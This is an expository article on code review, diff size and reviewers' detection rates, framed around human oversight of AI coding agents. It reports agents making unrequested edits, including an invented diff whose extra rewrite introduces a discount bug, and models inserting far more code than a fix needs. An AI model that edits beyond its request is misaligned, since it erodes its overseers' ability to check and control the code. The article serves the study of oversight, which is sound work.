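# Code review, diff size and human oversight of AI-written code

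## Code review, diff size and the oversight question

In code review, a programmer other than the author reads a change to a program before it is added to the shared code. The reviewer seldom reads the whole program, and instead reads a diff, which shows the lines that the change adds, removes or alters. Programmers have reviewed one another's work in similar ways for decades. More recently, people have also begun reviewing the work of coding agents, which are AI systems that take a written request, edit the files and run the tests on their own. Agents also submit their work as diffs, and people oversee them mostly by reading those diffs. How much a reviewer notices in a diff therefore affects how much control people keep over code they did not write.

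### One change, from request to merge

For example, an online shop charges 5 euros for shipping and waives the fee on orders above 50 euros. A customer who spent exactly 50 euros complains, so the owner files a request for orders of 50 euros or more to ship free. An agent could respond with the following diff, where a minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign marks an added one.

```
-    if total > 50:
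+    if total >= 50:
```

Another agent might answer like this:

```
 def shipping_fee(order):
-    total = order.total
-    if total > 50:
+    order_value = order.total
+    if order_value >= 50:
         return 0
     return 5

 def loyalty_discount(years):
-    if years > 10:
-        return 0.15
-    if years > 5:
-        return 0.10
+    for limit, rate in [(10, 0.15), (5, 0.10)]:
+        if years >= limit:
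+            return rate
     return 0
```

Both diffs correct the check. The first is minimal, meaning it contains no more change than the task needs. The second also renames a variable and rewrites a neighbouring function. These are unrequested edits, meaning changed lines that the task neither asked for nor needed. They make the diff a tangled change, one that mixes several unrelated changes. The rewrite also introduces a bug. Customers of exactly five years used to get no loyalty discount, and now they get 10 percent. The bug has the same form as the correction the owner wanted, so a hurried reader could easily take it for part of the job.

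A model can change far more code than a fix requires. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) describes a Python function with a boundary error that a one-line change fixes. GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, deleted five lines and inserted 60, including input validation and code for resampling a curve. Both its version and the one-line fix passed the task's five tests. Zhu, Lim and Kan gave the same function to 20 leading models. Among those that passed the tests on all five attempts, each model's median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60.

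To get a diff into the shared code, its author usually opens a pull request (PR), which submits the diff and a description for review before anyone merges it. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes the steps at Google. The author previews the diff with the results of automatic checks, then sends it to one or more reviewers, who comment on particular lines. The author replies or uploads a new version. Once no comments remain open, a reviewer marks the change "LGTM", for "looks good to me", and the author can commit it. Over 80% of the changes in Google's logs went through at most one round of comments, and fewer than a quarter had more than one reviewer.

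A reviewer of the shop's first diff has one operator to check. A reviewer of the second might ask the author to remove the loyalty function, or might approve the whole diff. If the merged code then calculates discounts incorrectly, somebody may submit a revert, a later change that undoes the merged one. Researchers often use reverts as a sign of a defect, but only a rough one, because teams also revert sound changes when plans shift and repair many defects without reverting anything.

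Approvals are hard to interpret too. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of a company that told its staff to double their output with AI, separates substantive reviews, which contain at least one human-written comment, from silent approvals, in which a person approves without commenting. A silent approval may come from someone who read every line and found nothing wrong, or from someone who never opened the file. Silent approvals predate AI; most changes in the Google study drew no comment beyond the approval.

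Researchers use three measures of how well a review went. Detection rate, which many papers call review effectiveness, is the share of the defects present that the reviewer finds. Review efficiency is the number of defects found per hour, and review rate is the number of lines of code read per hour. A reviewer can be more efficient than a colleague and still miss more defects. Suppose a 300-line diff contains four defects. A reviewer who finds three of them in half an hour has a detection rate of 75%, an efficiency of six and a review rate of 600. A slower colleague who finds all four in an hour has a detection rate of 100%, an efficiency of four and a review rate of 300. Detection rate matters most for oversight, but it is also the hardest to measure because it requires knowing how many defects the code contained. Nobody knows that for ordinary work, so experimenters plant defects themselves.

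Some defects are hard to find at any review speed. A delocalized defect is one that a reviewer can find only, or much more easily, by combining knowledge of several parts of the code. If the shop's checkout page, in another file, still shows customers with a 50-euro basket a shipping cost of 5 euros, the two-line diff leaves a delocalized defect that a reviewer can't find by reading only those two lines.

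### How to count the size of a diff

Diff size usually means lines added plus lines removed, which is 2 for the shop's first diff and 11 for the second. Reviewers can also count files (one in each diff) or separate changed regions (one in the first, two in the second). Sadowski and colleagues studied about 9 million reviewed changes from 2014 to 2016 and found that the median change was 24 lines and about 90% of changes touched fewer than ten files.

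Line counts can mislead in fairly predictable ways. A programmer who moves a 40-line function to another file produces 80 changed lines without altering what the program does. A tool that re-indents a file can mark every line in it as changed. Sadowski and colleagues note that changes of more than about 1,250 lines at Google often consisted of generated code or large deletions. Neither needs the same reading as 1,250 lines of new logic. Line counts can also understate how much review a change needs, since reversing a security check can count as two lines, the same as correcting a typo in a comment.

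Tests and documentation especially distort comparisons of diff size between agents and people. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, ran 18 models through GitHub's Copilot CLI agent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 Python tasks, and kept the patches that solved the task. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer had, but outside test files the ratio was 1.09. Of the edits they classed as extra, 61% were in tests and 13% in documentation. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks, 58% of the extra edits were code. Readers therefore can't tell from the line count alone whether a ratio above two reflects a fix that is larger than necessary or an ordinary fix with many tests attached.

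The same study also uses a smaller unit, the contiguous block of changed lines. To decide whether a task needs a block, Goel and colleagues revert that block alone and rerun the tests. In the shop's second diff, restoring the old shipping lines brings back the reported problem, so a test for a 50-euro order fails and the block counts as needed. Restoring the old loyalty function breaks no such test, so that block counts as unneeded. The method doesn't flag the renamed variable, because it is in the same block as the correction. The method can also count needed blocks as unneeded, since tests never cover everything. It classed 33% of the code blocks in human developers' own patches as unneeded, but that share fell to 3% under a stricter check that also looked at changes in the program's behaviour. Goel and colleagues therefore treat their share of unneeded blocks as an upper bound.

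Zhu and colleagues go below the line, to tokens: the names, operators and punctuation marks of which code consists. They strip out comments and formatting, count the token insertions, deletions and substitutions between two versions of a function, and divide by the token count of the longer version. Call this distance *d*. With *C* for the broken function, *G* for the known minimal repair and *M* for the model's repair, the excess is

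*E* = *d*(*M*, *C*) − *d*(*G*, *C*).

The body of the shop's shipping function has 14 tokens. The minimal repair changes one (0.07) and the version with the renamed variable changes three (0.21), so the excess is 0.14. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs and chose the one in each pair that looked easier to review. Where they reached a decision, the measure matched the majority's choice 94.8% of the time. This is good evidence that excess edits make a patch look harder to review, but the exercise did not test whether developers catch fewer bugs in such a patch. The measure also requires a known minimal repair, which Zhu and colleagues had only because they had put the bugs into short functions themselves.

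### From inspection meetings to single changes

Code review is older than the practice of reading diffs. In 1976 Michael Fagan formalized the code inspection, which consisted of planning, an overview, individual preparation, a meeting, rework and follow-up. The author and reviewers sat in one room and looked for defects. Inspections found defects well, but they were slow and hard to schedule. *An Industrial Experience Report on Retro-inspection* (2022) describes how a company that had reviewed code for three decades dropped inspections because of time and cost, and moved to lighter reviews that people do in a software tool on their own schedule. Open-source projects mostly reviewed by email until the late 2000s, then adopted similar tools. In *Convergent Software Peer Review Practices* (2013), Rigby and Bird reported that projects at Google, Microsoft and the chip maker AMD had come to review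 in much the same way, including keeping changes small. The median change was 44 lines at AMD, compared with 263 in the older inspections at Lucent, a telecoms manufacturer. Reviews had also drifted from their original purpose. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bird and Bacchelli found that Microsoft's developers still gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing, but that the reviews dealt with defects less than expected.

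### Why people read diffs to oversee AI

The early employee who introduced code review at Google told Sadowski and colleagues that its main purpose was to make developers write code that others could understand, and that finding bugs was a welcome extra. Review has to do more than that when it is used to supervise an AI whose work nobody fully trusts.

Still, the choice is easy to understand. The review procedure already existed, and agents fitted into it without new tools. Software computes the diff from the files, so the diff is accurate even when the agent's summary of its work is not. The approval step also lets a person refuse a change before it takes effect. However, a diff shows only what will change in the code, not the commands the agent ran while working.

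The companies' own figures suggest how much now depends on this step. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that its model Claude had written more than 80% of merged code as of May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines merged to production, and Anthropic calls it conservative because its attribution of lines to Claude has gaps. In April, Pichai (2026) wrote in *Cloud Next '26* that 75% of new code at Google was AI-generated "and approved by engineers", but he did not explain how Google counts. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* puts the share at 25% in October 2024 and 50% in the autumn of 2025.

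Other sources give lower figures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked for traces of AI use in pull requests at 224 organizations, most of them prominent AI developers, and found them in 17% by the end of the study period. This figure covers only public repositories, counts pull requests whereas Anthropic counts lines, and misses AI use that leaves no trace. It therefore does not refute the companies' figures, but it is a reason not to assume they are typical. Fortune (2026) cites a study in *Science* that estimated that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions in the United States on GitHub, the main site for sharing code.

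At Anthropic, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company names human review as a new bottleneck. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes two opposing positions on how to respond. Guidelines from OWASP, a software security foundation, and Debian, a volunteer-run operating system project, require human review of every pull request. The software company StrongDM instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." More commonly, practice falls between these extremes. A person reviews the agent's diff, but the value of the review may depend on the diff's length.

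### Three claims

The first claim is that reviewers miss more in larger diffs. Experiments with planted defects have found that reviewers detect a smaller share of defects as the diff grows. The number of missed defects would rise with diff size even if the detection rate stayed constant. For example, if every 100 lines contain one defect and reviewers always find 60% of them, a 100-line diff lets 0.4 defects through on average and a 500-line diff lets two through. In that case, splitting the 500-line change into five pull requests would not reduce the number of missed defects.

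The second claim is that unrequested edits therefore weaken human oversight of agents. This inference assumes that the extra lines take as much of a reviewer's attention as other lines do. Some may take less, since a reviewer can pass over a renamed variable in a moment and may welcome an extra test. Others may take more. When an agent rewrites the loyalty function unasked, the reviewer has no request to check the new version against. Oversight also includes control over what the software does, so a shop owner who never agreed to a new discount rule has lost some control over the shop even if the rule works as written.

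The third claim is that minimality matters more for oversight than for correctness. The rival view is that small diffs are good mainly because they contain fewer errors, whoever reads them. For defects at least, a simple formula can separate the two effects. If a diff contains *D* defects and its reviewer finds a share *p* of them, *D* × (1 − *p*) escape. Bloat can raise *D*, which is a matter of correctness, or 1 − *p*, which is a matter of oversight. In an invented example, a minimal diff has 0.5 defects on average and its reviewer finds 70% of them, so 0.15 escape. A bloated diff has 1 defect on average and its reviewer finds 50%, so 0.5 escape. The number of defects has doubled, while the share missed has grown by a factor of only 1.67, so the third claim would be false in this case. If most of the harm comes from reviewers missing a larger share of defects, an automated reviewer that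 copes with long diffs could make minimality much less important. If most of it comes from added defects, agents should keep their diffs small even where no person will read them.

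## Experiments with planted defects

Ordinary review records show how many defects reviewers found but not how many they missed. When a change contains more defects (*D*), reviewers can find more of them while catching a smaller share (*p*). In an earlier analysis of open-source projects, reviewers found more defects in larger changes. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, suspect that the larger changes contained more defects and that reviewers caught a smaller share of them. They tested this by planting defects, so that *D* was known.

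The experimenter chooses which bugs to plant, and some bugs are much easier to spot than others, so a detection rate of 40% in an experiment does not mean that reviewers catch 40% of bugs at work. Diffs with planted bugs also contain far more bugs than usual. One participant in the experiment by Baum and colleagues said, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad." Comparisons between two conditions of the same experiment are more reliable, as long as the bugs in both are about equally hard to spot.

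### One small diff and two large ones

Baum and colleagues ran their experiment online for six weeks in 2017. Fifty people, 46 of them professionals, finished it in a median time of 84 minutes. They reviewed changes to jEdit, an open-source text editor that none of them had contributed to. Everyone started with a small diff that let users rearrange the columns of the editor's file browser, then reviewed two large diffs in random order. Diff A moved various file operations to a new interface for background tasks, and diff B let users combine whole-word search with pattern search.

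The reviewers saw the old and new code side by side in a browser, much as on GitHub, and had no time limit. Baum and colleagues asked them to report errors in the program's behavior and ignore style. Three of the defects were already in the original changes, and the researchers planted the rest. The defects ranged from a misspelled message to a fault that could stall the program.

| | Small diff | Large diff A | Large diff B |
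|---|---|---|---|
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Files | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Complexity (number of independent paths through the code) | 12 | 57 | 83 |
| Defects present | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Defects found, mean | 1.76 | 3.16 | 3.50 |
| Detection rate | 59% | 35% | 35% |
| Review time, mean | 8.5 min | 23.9 min | 26.9 min |
| Review rate, from the means | 220 lines/hour | 1,230 lines/hour | 520 lines/hour |

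The line counts cover the new version of the code as it first appeared on screen, including a little unchanged context, so they are not quite the added-plus-removed counts that most studies use.

Reviewers found 59% of the defects in the small diff and 35% in the large ones. They also found fewer per hour, 9.47 in the large diffs against 15.65 in the small one. The average reviewer missed 1.2 defects in the small diff, 5.8 in diff A and 6.5 in diff B. Much of that increase is because the large diffs contained more defects. If reviewers had found 59% of the defects in the large diffs too, they would still have missed 3.7 in A and 4.1 in B. The lower detection rate accounts for the other two or so missed in each.

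Diff A showed twice as many lines as diff B, yet reviewers found the same share of defects in both. This surprised Baum and colleagues, who wondered whether they had happened to pick two changes of similar difficulty, or whether detection stops falling beyond some size. Diff A was mostly moved code, which is quick to read, while diff B had trickier logic. Three diffs are too few to show how detection varies with size, and they don't support any particular line limit.

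### The same kind of bug in a small and a large diff

The averages compare different sets of bugs, and the bugs in the small diff may just have been easier. For their formal test, Baum and colleagues therefore used one type of bug that they had put into both the small diff and diff A. It is a method call with its arguments in the wrong order. In the small diff, one part of the code defines what happens when a user moves a column:

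```
protected void columnMoved(int from, int to)
```

Another part calls it with the two positions swapped:

```
columnMoved(e.getToIndex(), e.getFromIndex());
```

Each line looks fine alone. A reviewer has to hold the definition in mind while reading the call, which makes this a delocalized defect.

In the small diff, 38 of 50 reviewers (76%) found the swap. Diff A, a large diff, contained two such swaps. Of the 25 people who reviewed A as their first large diff, 9 (36%) found one swap and 8 (32%) found the other. Of the 25 who reviewed it last, 10 (40%) found the first of these swaps and 8 (32%) found the second.

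Each person reviewed both diffs, so the researchers could compare each person's results on the two. Among those who reviewed A first, ten caught the swap in the small diff but missed the first swap in A, and nobody did the opposite. If size made no difference, each of the ten would have been equally likely to miss either swap, and the chance of all ten missing only the one in A would be about one in a thousand. The other three comparisons gave similar results, and all four remained significant after a correction for multiple tests.

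### Is size the cause?

A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, but the two diffs differed in more than size. Everyone reviewed the small one first, as a warm-up. That could have helped reviewers, because they were fresh, or hurt them, because they did not yet know the tool or the code. Fatigue does not seem to explain much of the gap in the swapped-argument test, where reviewers did about as well when diff A came last as when it came before B. They did get tired or bored, though, and between the first large diff and the second, mean review time fell from 30 minutes to 21 and the mean number of defects found fell from 3.68 to 2.98.

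The larger diffs were also more complex, and Baum and colleagues did not try to separate size from complexity. Defects were sparser in the larger diffs too. The small diff had about one for every 10 lines, compared with one for every 23 in B and one for every 54 in A. A reviewer who finds a bug every few lines may stay more alert than one scrolling through moved code. If so, part of the measured effect would come from the rarity of bugs. That would be a problem for ordinary reviews, where bugs are much rarer than in any of these diffs.

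The formal test rests on three bugs of one type. The definition and the faulty call were close together in the small diff, but they can be much further apart in a diff of 490 lines. Distance is arguably part of what makes a large diff hard to review, so this limits the finding's scope more than it weakens the finding. A larger diff might reduce detection less for bugs visible in a single line.

The effect of the dropouts is harder to assess. Ninety-two people submitted the small review but only 50 finished all three, and most of the others gave up during a large one. Those who left had less practice at reviewing and had done worse on the small diff. Many of them would probably have found little in the large diffs, so leaving them out makes the gap look too small. But some of those who stayed had done well on the small diff only by luck, and their scores would tend to fall afterwards whatever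 the size of the next diff, which would make the gap look too large. Baum and colleagues expect that a more representative group would have shown stronger effects.

The experiment is good evidence that reviewers miss a larger share of defects in a large, complicated diff than in a small, simple one. It is much weaker evidence about length alone. It can't be used to estimate how many more defects reviewers would miss because of 20 extra lines, such as those an agent adds to a diff by renaming a few variables. Baum and colleagues suggest that a later experiment could use artificial changes to separate size from complexity. To test the effect of unrequested edits, such an experiment could give some reviewers a fix containing a set of bugs, and others the same fix and bugs surrounded by extra edits.

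### Working memory and delocalized defects

Working memory holds information for short periods while a person is using it. Baum and colleagues thought it might limit what a reviewer can find, because understanding a change often means remembering one piece of code while reading another. At the end of the session, 45 participants took a test in which they had to remember letters while solving simple sums between one letter and the next. They got a point for each letter recalled, up to 50.

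Working memory scores had almost no correlation with how many ordinary defects reviewers found. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, was −0.01. For delocalized defects, there was a modest but statistically significant correlation of 0.24. Some reviewers with high scores still found few delocalized defects, while those with low scores rarely found many. Baum and colleagues conclude that a good working memory improves a reviewer's chances of finding such defects but does not guarantee it. They could not change anyone's working memory, so another trait correlated with it may be responsible.

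The published averages also allow a rough comparison, which the researchers did not test, between delocalized defects and all others. Reviewers found 76% of the delocalized defects in the small diff, 35% in A and 21% in B, compared with 50%, 35% and 41% of the other defects. Detection fell much more steeply for delocalized defects, but the small diff contained only one of them, so the difference may reflect that particular bug more than the category. Still, the difference fits the working-memory result and suggests that an average detection rate could understate how much detection drops for bugs that involve several parts of the code.

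Baum and colleagues also tested their earlier proposal that a review tool should put related pieces of a change next to each other, so that the reviewer has less to remember. For each large diff, they built orders that followed this principle and orders that violated it. The median reviewer found 10.1 defects an hour with the orders that followed it and 7.0 with those that violated it, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.26).

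The gap was most noticeable where both orders kept each file's changes together, at 8.7 against 5.5 defects an hour, but only 18 people took part in that comparison. The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants in total, and dropouts had left the groups uneven. Twenty-six reviewers called the badly ordered diff the more complicated of the two, while 13 said the opposite. The experiment was too small to show whether order helps.

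### Overload or less effort

A large diff could lower the detection rate in two different ways. The reviewer may try as hard as before but miss defects because there is too much to keep in mind, or may decide, perhaps without noticing, that reading 490 lines carefully is not worth the effort.

If overload were the main cause, the performance of people with less working memory should have dropped more from the small diff to the large ones. Baum and colleagues tested this and found no effect close to significant. But the test was not very sensitive, because half of the participants scored 45 or more out of 50 on the memory test, leaving few low scorers to compare.

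The reading times suggest that reviewers put less effort into diffs A and B. They went through B more than twice as fast as the small diff, and through A more than five times as fast. Part of the difference has other causes, since they had to learn the tool during the small review and could skim the moved code in A. But time was also the best predictor of how many defects a person found in total, and each additional 15 minutes was associated with about one more defect. Sixteen of the participants came from a single company and did the reviews one at a time in a quiet room. This group found 43% of the defects, at 8.8 an hour, while the online group found 36%, at 10.4 an hour. However, slower reviewers may simply be more conscientious, and writing down more bugs takes longer.

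The rewards may also have encouraged haste. Baum and colleagues raffled three prizes of 200 euros among participants who found more defects per hour than the median, so anyone hoping for a prize had a reason to stop reviewing a large diff after finding the easy bugs.

Baum and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right, and the two may overlap, since a reviewer who feels overwhelmed by a diff might skim it. If reviewers mostly stop too early, a team could improve reviews by giving them more time or holding them to a slower pace. If they are overloaded, more time would help less, and the team would have to change what reviewers read.

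### Splitting a tangled change

Di Biase and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, tested whether dividing up large diffs helps reviewers. Their 28 participants were 12 software developers, 6 doctoral students and 10 master's students. Each participant first added three features to JPacman, a small open-source version of Pac-Man, so that nobody would be reviewing completely unfamiliar code.

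The participants then reviewed two unrelated changes. One implemented the behaviour of an enemy in the game, and the other moved a method shared by several enemy classes into their parent class. Together the changes covered about 100 lines in seven files and contained three planted defects. Half of the participants received both changes in a single pull request, and the other half received a separate pull request for each change.

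Splitting the pull request did not help reviewers find more defects. The 14 people with the tangled version found 20 defects between them, out of a possible 42, and the 14 with the split version found 17. The difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.6). Reviews took about 14 minutes for the tangled version and 13 for the split one, and both groups understood the purpose of the changes equally well.

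Reviewers of the tangled version did raise more false alarms, reporting six bugs that weren't there, while reviewers of the split version reported one. One of the six was a complaint that only a single class used a certain method, although other classes in the same family used it too. Di Biase and colleagues noticed in screen recordings that reviewers of the split version looked up more of the surrounding code, which may be why they made fewer such mistakes.

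The result on false alarms is fragile. It depends on seven comments, and the reported *p* of 0.03 would not be significant after the usual correction for testing three outcomes, which the researchers chose not to apply. They also cite an earlier study by Tao and Kim in which students did review tasks better with untangled changes in a similar amount of time, so the evidence on splitting is mixed.

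With 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from splitting. Only one participant found the third defect, so the groups could realistically differ on only two. A rough 95% interval for the effect of splitting, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, runs from 0.8 fewer defects found per reviewer to 0.4 more. The gap that Baum and colleagues measured, 35% versus 59%, would mean 0.7 more defects found out of three, and an improvement that large seems unlikely here.

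The two experiments varied different things, so their results don't contradict each other. Baum and colleagues compared a little code with a lot of code. Di Biase and colleagues gave everyone the same 100 lines with the same three defects, and changed only whether the lines arrived in one package or two. A reviewer who tires, or who has set aside fifteen minutes, has the same amount of code to review either way. The diff was also fairly short, so there may have been little overload for splitting to reduce.

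In the online shop example, if the agent put the loyalty rewrite into its own pull request, the owner would still have 11 changed lines to check. If the agent had never made the rewrite, the owner would have 4. The experiment by di Biase and colleagues tested splitting a change into separate pull requests, but not leaving part of it out. It also required participants to review both halves, whereas a real owner could close an unwanted pull request unread and would then have less to read.

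### Attention within a single diff

Diff size may also matter because reviewers treat the end of a diff differently from the beginning. GitHub and similar tools list the changed files alphabetically, and most people start at the top. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues asked 106 people to review a change of five files, each 44 to 63 lines long. They planted one bug in the first file and another in the last. For about half of the participants, they swapped the positions of these two files by renaming them.

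One of the bugs is much like the fault in the online shop. According to the code's documentation, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get a 10% discount, but the code checks for a level greater than 2, so customers at level 2 get no discount. When the file with this bug came first, 34 of 56 reviewers (61%) found the bug. When it came last, 18 of 50 (36%) did. Fregnan and colleagues report this as 64% lower odds, where the odds are the number of reviewers who found the bug divided by the number who didn't. The detection rate fell less, by about two fifths.

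The other bug was a missing `break`, a command that stops a program from continuing into the next case in a list. Without it, the shop in the experiment applied the wrong shipping charge to British addresses. The bug was found by 26 of 50 reviewers when it was in the first file and by 24 of 56 when it was in the last, a difference that could well be due to chance.

Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the missing `break` is easier to catch late in a review because people recognize it as a pattern. One participant reported checking for it habitually after having made the mistake before. Finding the membership bug requires comparing the documentation with the code. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Position had a clear effect on one bug and an unclear effect on the other, and with this few reviewers the difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

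The participants had the first file on their screens for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, although the files were similar in length. That looks like declining effort, even in a diff of at most 280 lines. However, participants who spent longer on the whole review were no more likely to find either bug, which differs from Baum and colleagues' finding. Reviewers were mostly unaware of the effect of file position. When Fregnan and colleagues showed them the membership bug afterwards, 73% said its position had not influenced whether they found it.

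The experiment kept the size of the diff constant, so it can't show directly that longer diffs lead to more missed bugs. But it suggests one way they might. Each extra file early in the list pushes later files further down, including files the task required. If an agent edits an unrelated file whose name starts with "a", the reviewer may have less attention left by the time they reach the real fix.

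Outside the laboratory, the pattern is clearer for comments than for bugs. In 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects, Fregnan and colleagues found that later files received fewer comments, even after they allowed for the number of changed lines and for test files. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for an effect on bugs in 330,343 pull requests that each changed more than one file. They counted a file as having a missed bug if the next pull request that changed it fixed a bug in it. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of those in thirtieth position had a missed bug, but the correlation between position and missed bugs was only 0.02.

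Rahman and colleagues also found the lowest rate of missed bugs in pull requests of around ten files, with higher rates in very small and very large ones. This is only weak evidence against the idea that smaller is always safer, because the measure is crude. It marks more than half of all files as having contained a missed bug, identifies fixes by words such as "fix" and "error" in the descriptions of changes, and doesn't show whether the bug was already there during the review. Files that change often also tend to have a bug fix next, whoever reviewed them. A real effect of position could be almost undetectable in data like these, so the much smaller experiment deserves more weight on this point.

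### Code that reviewers believe an AI wrote

The planted-defect results above all come from code that people wrote. Reviewers may read more carefully when they know a machine wrote the code, or they may trust it too much. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, studied this by tracking the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organizations. Each participant reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. All of the code came from open-source projects and predated ChatGPT, but in two of the files the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool called CodeForgeAI. They rotated the labels, so the same passage was labelled for some participants and not for others.

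People looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% when the code was more complex. The length of their eye movements, which Khojah and colleagues use as a sign of how thoroughly someone reads, stayed about the same. In interviews afterwards, 20 participants said they had judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria. The other 12 had changed their criteria, for instance by paying more attention to the logic. Fourteen used the prompt shown in the label, and some of them treated it as a requirement to check the code against.

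Some of the additional time may have nothing to do with AI. The researchers highlighted the labelled passages on the screen, and highlighting attracts attention regardless of the label. The participants also knew that a device was recording where they looked, which is not normally true of someone approving many pull requests in an afternoon.

Khojah and colleagues planted faults in all four files to make the reviews realistic, but they told participants that their performance would not be assessed, and they did not count how many faults anyone found. The experiment gives some reason to think that reviewers don't automatically approve AI-written code, but it can't show whether looking longer helped them catch more bugs. Because the files were all of similar length, it also can't show whether the extra care would last through a diff of several hundred lines.

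## What records of human code review show

Experiments with planted defects have used unusually buggy code and at most about a hundred reviewers. Records of ordinary reviews cover thousands of changes and are the basis for the most widely repeated advice on diff size, which is to review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, at fewer than 300 to 500 lines an hour. The source usually cited for this advice is a study at Cisco. Smart Bear Software, which sold the review tool Cisco used, analysed the data and published the results.

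### The study behind the 200-to-400-line rule

In a ten-month study that ended in May 2006, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change to MeetingPlace, Cisco's conferencing software, before it entered the shared code. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines, which works out to an average of 1,280 lines per review. The developers used Smart Bear's tool, which displayed the old and new code side by side and recorded the lines under review, the hours spent and the defects that reviewers logged. Jason Cohen, Smart Bear's founder, told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that this was production code and "not an academic setting".

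The defect log was unreliable, so Smart Bear picked 300 reviews at random and counted defects from the discussions. The full report, as Conley describes it in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, defines a defect as any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, so a clearer variable name counts as much as a fix for a crash. The sampled reviews found an average of 32 defects per thousand lines, but 61% found none, and the rest ranged fairly evenly from 10 to 130 per thousand lines.

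In reviews of fewer than 200 lines, reviewers often found several times the average number of defects per thousand lines. Above 200 lines, that rate dropped sharply. AgileConnection concludes that 200 lines is a good limit and 400 "the absolute maximum". It says the rate drops because reviewers don't want to spend weeks on one review, so they do a worse job on each file when there is more code.

Smart Bear had a commercial interest in the results. The study found that quick reviews in the company's tool were as effective as formal inspections and uncovered defects about seven times faster, but Conley points out that Cisco ran no inspections for comparison. The size limit is less obviously self-serving, since a team could follow it with any tool, but its main weakness is the measure used to support it.

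### Why defects per line can't settle the matter

AgileConnection uses defect density, the number of defects found per line of code, as a measure of "review effectiveness". If two reviewers read the same code, the one who finds more defects is more effective. Using defect density to compare reviews of different code would be fair only if every change had the same number of defects per line before review.

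If reviewers find two defects in a 100-line change and two in a 500-line change, the density of defects found falls from 20 per thousand lines to 4. Whether the detection rate also falls depends on how many defects each change contained.

| | 100 lines | 500 lines, same number of defects | 500 lines, same defects per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects present | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Defects found | 2 | 2 | 2 |
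| Found per thousand lines | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 50% | 10% |

In symbols, with *D* defects present in *n* lines and a detection rate of *p*,

defects found per line = (*D* / *n*) × *p*.

A chart of defects found per line against diff size can't show whether a drop comes from the code containing fewer defects per line or from reviewers finding a smaller share of them. Large changes often include moved or generated code, which may contain few defects per line. In the experiment by Baum and colleagues, where the number of defects in the code was known, reviewers found about 15 defects per thousand lines in one large diff and 6 in the other, but the detection rate was 35% in both.

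Very small changes also exaggerate how steeply defect density falls with size. A single defect in a 20-line change gives a density of 50 per thousand lines, well above the Cisco average, so the density for a small change is either zero or high. Because density is the number of defects divided by size, it would fall as changes grew even if the number of defects found were unrelated to size.

The same ambiguity appears elsewhere in the Cisco data. In about 15% of the reviews, authors had added notes to guide the reviewer through the change. These reviews never had a defect density above 30, and the most common result was no defects. Smart Bear thought that authors might have caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or that reviewers might have just checked the code against the notes without thinking further. The company read 300 annotated reviews, found that reviewers in many of them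 argued with the notes or raised questions about other code, and chose the first explanation. Conley found the second more convincing and wanted to know how often reviewers had found defects in the annotated lines.

Smart Bear interpreted low defect density as a sign of good code when authors had annotated their changes, and as a sign of poor reviewing when the change was large. Both interpretations may be right, but the density figures alone don't support either. For the annotated reviews, Smart Bear did look for further evidence in the discussions.

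### Reading speed and preparation

The advice on speed has a similar problem. Cisco reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour were above average in defect density, while 87% of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour were below average. But density divides by lines and speed multiplies by them, so the two are linked by arithmetic:

defects per line = defects per hour ÷ lines per hour.

According to the report, teams can expect to find about 15 defects an hour. A reviewer who does so while reading 469 lines an hour finds 32 defects per thousand lines, which is the study's average density. If the hourly count stays the same, density falls below that average as soon as the reviewer reads faster than 469 lines an hour. The dividing line at 400 to 450 lines an hour is close to that speed, so it may reflect this arithmetic rather than the point at which reviewers start to miss defects.

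Slower reading may well help. If a reviewer finds 15 defects an hour at any reading speed, spending longer on the same diff will uncover more defects. But buggy code also takes longer to review, and the overall averages can't separate these two effects.

The speed and size results are also hard to reconcile. According to Conley, the study found no clear relation between the size of a change and how fast people read it, and reported that reviewers found a constant number of defects per hour. If both were exactly true, defect density would not fall as changes got larger. The constant hourly rate is probably the weaker claim. It is based on 94% of reviews finding fewer than 20 defects an hour, a threshold that is easy to stay under when most reviews find none. Some small reviews also had much higher rates, according to the report.

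Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied review rate with more suitable data. They used two sets of 371 and 246 programs from the Personal Software Process, a method in which developers log their time and defects at every step. Defects found in later steps, such as testing, partly show what the review missed, so researchers can estimate the share it caught. Kemerer and Paulk analysed how review rate affected this share while controlling for several other factors. Witter dos Santos and Nunes (2018), in *Investigating the effectiveness of peer code review in distributed software development*, cite the study among those that favour a limit on lines per hour.

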